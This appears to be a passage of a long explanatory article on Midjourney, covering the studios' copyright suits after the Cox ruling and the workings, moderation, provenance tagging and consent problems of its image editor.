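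Midjourney defends the pictures by saying that people have legitimate reasons to make them, including non-commercial fan art, experiments and social criticism. It says it can't know which pictures infringe unless an owner identifies them and explains how someone is using them, and that the studios should have sent takedown notices for specific images. This argument has some force, because fair use often depends on purpose, and a parody of Yoda differs from a T-shirt for sale. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* raises the possibility that the studios will have to argue over each picture separately. But a takedown notice removes a picture only after Midjourney has made it, and the studios want filters that act earlier, like those Midjourney already uses to block some violence and nudity.

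Midjourney also accuses the studios of hypocrisy, since dozens of its subscribers use the studios' corporate email addresses. *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to disclose some data about their own use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. Midjourney then asked for a review of that ruling, and *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026) covers its demands. Studio employees' subscriptions may bear on whether the studios suffered harm, but they hardly give Midjourney permission to copy characters such as Yoda.

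### Who makes the copy

Whoever makes the copy is the direct infringer, and the copyright owner doesn't have to prove that they intended to break the law. A company can also be secondarily liable for its users' copying in two ways. It is vicariously liable if it can control the copying and profits directly from it, and contributorily liable if it contributes to the copying in a sufficiently blameworthy way.

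Disney and Universal say Midjourney is the direct infringer. They also claim secondary infringement, but only in case the court decides that subscribers make the copies. Midjourney calls its platform "an instrument for user expression" that creates pictures only at users' direction.

Whether Midjourney or the user does the copying may depend on who supplies the character's appearance. A user who types "Yoda with lightsaber" contributes three words, and everything that makes Yoda recognisable, including his ears and robe, comes from the model. The studios trace this to Midjourney's choice of training pictures, which gives them a good argument that the company does the copying. If a user instead uploads the heroine of a little-known webcomic that Midjourney never trained on, her whole design comes from the upload, and Midjourney's role is closer to that of a company that provides a photocopier.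 A court could still find that Midjourney makes the copy, because its servers produce the picture, but the user is a much more plausible copier than in the Yoda example.

Many cases would fall between copying from the upload and copying from the model's training. If the reference is a film still of Yoda, both may shape the result, and their effects are hard to separate. A user can also generate Spider-Man from a text prompt and then use that image with --cref to repeat him throughout a comic, without uploading any outside picture. The first copy then comes from Midjourney's model, and Midjourney recommended using its own images with this feature.

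### After the Cox ruling

Secondary liability became harder to prove in March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that knowing they do so is not enough. A copyright owner can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) predicts "profound implications" for AI companies.

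In July 2026 Midjourney asked Judge John Kronstadt to reject the studios' contributory claim on this basis. MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports that Midjourney argued that a provider is not liable merely because some users exploit its service, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) notes that OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy.

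The studios opposed the motion in August. MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026) reports their two main arguments, that the motion does not address vicarious liability and that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of intent. Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case* reports that they also argued that Cox allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement.

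The studios' best allegations of encouragement concern the public gallery, where Midjourney displays pictures of Deadpool and Shrek with the prompts that produced them. Warner also alleges that Midjourney's video tool at first refused to animate many pictures of Warner's characters, and that in August 2025 the company removed this block and advertised "fewer blocked jobs". If this is true, Midjourney could recognise the characters and chose to let them through. That supports vicarious liability, which requires control, but it is weaker evidence of encouragement, because a company may loosen a filter only to avoid blocking innocent requests.

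Judges have let similar claims continue in other cases since Cox. In May 2026 a judge in the same Los Angeles court refused to dismiss the studios' direct and secondary claims against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a contributory claim that survived against the chip maker NVIDIA. That claim focused on scripts in NVIDIA's software that allegedly downloaded a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. Character references differ from those scripts because authors can use character references just as well with their own characters.

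If the studios lost their contributory claim, they would still have their direct and vicarious claims. The webcomic artist's direct claim is weaker, because the user supplied the heroine. For a contributory claim after Cox, she would have to show that Midjourney intended its upload tool for infringement. For vicarious liability, courts in California require a link between the company's profits and the copying of the plaintiff's own works. Disney can plausibly argue that people subscribe to make pictures of Spider-Man, but hardly anyone subscribes for the heroine of an obscure webcomic. The artist could still sue the user if she could identify them.

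Kronstadt had not ruled on the motion by mid-October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). He combined the two suits in November 2025. No court has yet decided whether Midjourney's pictures of the studios' characters infringe. On 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement that requires Midjourney to give the studios' lawyers a complete copy of the pictures and videos it used to train image models V4 to V8 and its video model. The data should show which of the studios' pictures Midjourney trained on, and so help establish how much of each copied character came from the company and how much from its users.

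## The web editor and the alteration of real photographs

Unlike Describe and the reference parameters, the web editor changes the original picture. Its first version, announced in August 2024 in Midjourney's *Image Editor and More*, put the existing tools for repainting an area, panning and zooming out on one screen. According to VentureBeat's *Midjourney releases new unified AI image editor on the web*, a new brush for marking areas replaced a square selector and a lasso. This version worked only on Midjourney's own images. In late October 2024, the company opened the editor to external images, including photographs, and added retexturing.

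### A crown for a cat

Inpainting regenerates a marked area and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Midjourney demonstrates this in its editor manual by adding a crown to a photograph of a cat. The user drags the top of the frame upwards to make room, then erases the area where the crown will sit, types a description and presses "Submit Edit". Midjourney returns four versions. A second brush restores anything the user erased by mistake, and the Smart Select tool outlines an object after a few clicks on it.

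Midjourney does not explain how it fills the gap. In one published method, the program fills the erased area with static and removes the noise step by step, as it would for a new picture. After each step it combines two images:

x = m·g + (1 − m)·o

Here g is the partly finished picture from the network, o is the original photograph with the same amount of noise mixed in, and m is 1 in the erased area and 0 elsewhere. The network therefore receives the real fur and light around the gap as input at every step, so the crown is lit roughly like the cat. At the end, everything outside the erased area is the original photograph. Values of m between 0 and 1 along the border blend the generated picture with the original and hide the seam.

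Outpainting uses the same method to fill an empty strip outside the frame, such as the space above the cat's head. An inpainted gap usually has picture on all sides, but the new strip touches the photograph along only one edge, so the prompt and the model's training determine more of it. The extension is invented even when it looks right, because the photograph doesn't show what was outside the frame.

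Midjourney's launch announcement, *External Image Editor*, listed some known faults. The editor might not follow a request for something "extremely out of place" or for a change to a tiny region. If a user placed a tiny head in a scene and asked for the rest of the person, the body could come out too big, and Midjourney advised making the head bigger. The trouble with tiny regions is probably due to compression. Stable Diffusion first compresses each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one cell, so a mark 24 pixels wide spans about three cells, too few for a face or a word. Midjourney may compress its pictures in a similar way.

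### A living room at night

Retexturing keeps the shapes in a picture but changes how they look. Midjourney describes it as a mode that "estimates the shape of the scene" and then changes all the lighting, materials and surfaces.

ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang, Anyi Rao and Maneesh Agrawala published in 2023, does something similar for Stable Diffusion. A separate network first turns the photograph into a depth map, a grey image in which the brightness of each point shows how near it is to the camera. ControlNet freezes the original generator and trains a copy of part of it to use the depth map. In simplified form, each connected part of the generator then produces

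F(x) + Z(C(x, d))

where F is the frozen part, C is the copy, d is the depth map and Z is a connecting layer whose weights all start at zero. At first Z adds nothing, so the generator works exactly as before. Training then strengthens the connection gradually, and the model learns to follow depth without losing what it already knew about making pictures.

Tom's Guide's *Forget Photoshop* suggests using the editor on a photograph of a living room, to change the walls or make the room look as if it were night. Suppose the photograph shows a room in daylight and the prompt is "living room at night, dark green walls, leather sofa, lamplight". A system guided only by depth would treat the contents of the room roughly like this:

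| In the photograph | In the depth map | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric sofa | Its shape and distance | A leather sofa of much the same shape, in the same place |
| White walls | Flat surfaces | Dark green walls |
| Family portrait on the wall | Almost nothing | A different picture, or none |
| Patterned rug | Hardly distinct from the floor | A different rug, or bare boards |
| Daylight | Nothing | Lamplight |

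Erasing the walls and inpainting them is better for someone who only wants to see them in green, because retexturing would also replace a family portrait in the room. Retexturing suits someone who wants ideas for the whole room. It also works on drawings, because a sketch supplies shapes even though it has no materials or lighting to keep.

### Editing by instruction

For almost two years, the editor lagged behind the rest of Midjourney. It began on V6.1, and in the summer of 2026 Midjourney's manual still listed V6.1 as the version for inpainting and outpainting, although V8.2 was already out for new pictures. The Edit model, released on 27 August 2026, closed this gap. According to Midjourney's *Edit Model for V8*, the model handles inpainting, outpainting and written instructions. It also accepts up to four reference images, which lets it replace Omni Reference.

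The main change for users is that they can request an edit with a written instruction, instead of erasing an area and describing what should appear there, as the older editor required. Midjourney's new manual page, *Edit Model*, gives examples such as "let's see this image from behind" and "make this silver knight ride the horse of fire holding the sword of flowers", with the knight, horse and sword each taken from an attached picture.

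| Task | Earlier editor | Edit model |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the walls green | Erase the walls and describe new ones | Write "make the walls dark green" |
| Give the cat a particular crown | Add a picture of the crown as a layer, position it and erase around it | Attach both pictures and write what to do |
| Turn a photograph into a pencil sketch | Open the Retexture tab and write a prompt | Ask for a sketch, with a style reference if wanted |
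| Show an object from behind | No tool for it | Ask for the view |

The view from behind is as much an invention as the strip above the cat, because the camera never recorded it.

InstructPix2Pix, which Tim Brooks, Aleksander Holynski and Alexei Efros developed for Stable Diffusion, shows how a model can learn to follow instructions. They trained it on about 450,000 artificial examples, each with a picture, an instruction and the picture after the change. To edit a photograph, the program estimates the noise without the photograph or the instruction (e₀), with the photograph alone (e₁) and with both (e₂). It then uses

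e₀ + a(e₁ − e₀) + b(e₂ − e₁)

Raising a keeps the result closer to the photograph, and raising b makes the program follow the instruction more strongly. The two settings work against each other, so a high b can change parts of the picture that the instruction doesn't cover.

Unrequested changes matter most in portraits. Tech Times UK's *'I Don't Know Who That Person Is'* (2026) reports that an AI edit of a workplace photograph smoothed away the signs of Rhiannon Morgan's rare skin condition. In tests by BBC Wales, several AI tools removed visible differences from pictures of people. Confining an edit to an erased area protects better against this, as long as the face lies outside that area. The Edit model still offers this method inside the editor, and a careful user would choose it for a photograph of a real person.

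gen-ai.news' *Edit Image Quality Update* (2026) describes a fix, made about a day after the model's launch, for poor image quality in some edits. Midjourney warns that characters' features can get mixed up when a prompt has several references, and recommends putting the characters in one reference image.

### Who could use the editor

Before the October 2024 launch, Holz wrote on Discord that Midjourney would restrict the new features because they were so powerful, but was "not sure how to precisely restrict deployment". TechRadar's *Meld your photos with your imagination* quotes his plan to survey users to find out what share of them each possible limit would admit. Midjourney limited access to people who had made at least 10,000 images, had a yearly membership or had subscribed monthly for the past 12 months. That August, users had needed to make only ten images before they could start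 creating on the website.

These limits selected users for loyalty rather than good intentions, but they kept the number of edits low while human moderators learned what to look for, and long-standing subscribers have more to lose from a ban. The limits lasted about six months, until Midjourney opened the external editor to every membership tier, as it announced in *Editor improvements and more*. Fla also reported the change in April 2025 in *Midjourney unveils updated image editor with layers and smart selection*. Midjourney also said in its post that its moderation had become smarter and would block fewer prompts.

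That moderation uses an AI system to check the prompt, the uploaded image, the erased area and the result together. A filter that checks only prompts would miss many abusive edits. For example, "a red bikini" is harmless if the user has erased an empty shop window, but it is a request to undress a woman if the user has erased her coat. Checking the result can catch problems that the other checks miss. Midjourney wrote that this might be "the most intelligent AI moderator ever", but gave no figures in its launch post for how often the system blocks innocent edits or lets abusive ones through.

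Midjourney's rules require users to have rights to the images they upload and forbid disrespectful or offensive edits of real people, including sexualised deepfakes. Offenders face suspension or a ban without a refund. Neither rule expressly requires the consent of the person in the picture. A photographer normally owns the copyright in a portrait, so he could satisfy the first rule and still alter the sitter's face against her wishes, as long as Midjourney did not regard the change as abusive.

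Uploaded pictures and their edits are visible only to the user who made them, unlike ordinary Midjourney images, which other users can often see. This protects the privacy of people in the photographs. But other subscribers can't notice and report an abusive edit on the site, so enforcement depends more on Midjourney's own checks.

### The hidden tag

People who come across an edited photograph elsewhere need a way to tell that it has been edited. In 2023 the IPTC, a standards body for news media, announced that Midjourney would label its files as AI-generated in their metadata, the information a file carries alongside the picture. The IPTC's vocabulary has a separate value for pictures that combine AI-generated material with something else. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Extracts Composite Images With Trained Algorithmic Media Types* (2024) quotes inpainting and outpainting as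 Google's examples.

Midjourney now has its own checker. Midjourney's *Content Authenticity* explains that every image the company delivers carries a small ID tag hidden in the file, and that anyone can upload a picture to a free page to look for it. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that this section was added to Midjourney's documentation between 12 and 18 August 2026. "Every image" should include edited photographs, although Midjourney doesn't mention them separately. When the checker finds a valid tag, it reports "This image was created with Midjourney". That would be misleading for a real photograph of a street in which a user has changed one sign, since nearly everything in the picture came from a camera.

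The tag is also easy to lose. Midjourney says that screenshots, edits and most social media sites remove it, so a picture without a tag may still have been made with Midjourney. Some competitors use sturdier methods. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* says the company began adding Content Credentials, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin, to its images in 2024. Sites can strip these too, but a watermark in the pixels, such as Google's SynthID, can survive the removal of metadata.

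A California law in force since 2 August 2026 may require more than Midjourney's tag provides. HaystackID's *California's AI Transparency Act arrives alongside Europe's Article 50* explains that AI companies with more than a million monthly users must offer a free detector and put a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images. The disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The companies must also offer users a visible label. Under the text reproduced in Orrick's *California AI Transparency Act and Amendment2*, this label applies to images their systems "created or altered", which includes edited photographs. Each violation can cost $5,000 a day. HaystackID cites reports from that summer that found neither Content Credentials nor a known watermark in Midjourney's pictures, but adds that these reports do not establish a violation.

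From January 2027, California will also forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data from images. The ban covers only data that follows a widely adopted standard, so it will protect Midjourney's tag only if the tag follows one.

Detectors in general are still unreliable. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes an August 2026 survey, conducted with the human rights group WITNESS, of 13 companies, including Midjourney. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one company's detector correctly identified every image that the company's own AI tool had made.

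### Edits without consent

Within days of the launch, a user named Halim Alrasihi changed the race of a model in an image. Digital Trends' *Midjourney's AI image editing reimagines your uploaded photos* presented this as a sign that AI images are nearly impossible to control. The article also describes how another user replaced a cake with a stack of computer chips in a picture of Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia. That user wrote that the day before was "the last day reality could be discerned from fiction".

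The cake was a joke that few people would mind. The change of race is harder to judge. It is not sexual, and whether it is disrespectful depends on how the picture is used. An advertiser could hire one model and present her as several women of different races, which would deceive customers and take work from other models. Midjourney's moderator cannot check for this because it has access only to the picture.

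TechRadar raised the wider concern that people would alter pictures of others without permission, and suggested that competitors might have held back for that reason. An altered photograph can deceive more easily than an invented one because most of it is real. In *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots*, Dupré (2026) found accounts on X that changed celebrities' bodies in real photographs, apparently to earn money from views. One put Miley Cyrus's face on a photograph of Lena Dunham and asked how her body had changed so fast. These posts show the harm such editing can do, whichever program the accounts used.

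In March 2024, before Midjourney's editor accepted uploads, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, independently tested Midjourney and three other generators with 40 prompts for election disinformation. One prompt asked for a photograph of Joe Biden ill in a hospital bed. Midjourney produced misleading pictures in 65% of its tests, compared with 41% across all four generators. The results give some idea of how Midjourney handled real people at the time, but the group used only text prompts, so they do not cover the editor or the moderator that Midjourney introduced with it.

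Midjourney's case for the editor rests on creative freedom. It hoped that people would remodel their living rooms and imagine new clothes, and that better moderation would "reduce false positives and give people more freedom than ever". False refusals are a real problem, and according to the manual, filters may block "seemingly innocent prompts". PetaPixel's *Midjourney's 'Powerful' AI Image Editor Lets You Alter Any Image* (2024) describes how the singer Grimes, who had early access, made pictures of herself in fantastical outfits and asked for seamstresses who could sew them. A strict filter might prevent this use. But a stranger could upload the same photographs and request the same outfits, and a moderator could not tell from the images which user had her consent. A ban on editing real people would stop both. Checking faces against users' identities might distinguish them, but Midjourney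 would then have to collect its customers' biometric data.

Defenders can also point out that these edits are available elsewhere. Digital Trends noted in 2024 that Gemini, ChatGPT, Grok and Copilot could edit images similarly, and Adobe (2026) describes an assistant in Photoshop that makes edits from written requests. Withdrawing Midjourney's editor would therefore do little to stop a determined forger. The argument is weaker against safeguards, because every company could use it to excuse having none, and because many people who alter a photograph on impulse would not look for another program. Adobe also attaches Content Credentials to its AI output, so an edit can be harder to trace if it is made in Midjourney instead of Photoshop.

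Since 2 December 2026 the EU's AI Act has banned AI "nudification" apps, which make sexual images from ordinary photographs of people. Midjourney's editor has many other uses, and its rules already forbid sexualised deepfakes. But inpainting can replace clothing with bare skin, so the difference between a general editor and a banned app depends partly on whether the filters work. The ban does not cover edits that change a person's race or falsely show weight gain, for which the EU relies on disclosure. According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*, companies whose generators were already on the market also had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a way that software can detect. HaystackID notes an exception for standard editing that does not substantially alter the original, which would presumably cover brightening a photograph but not changing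 the race of the person in it.
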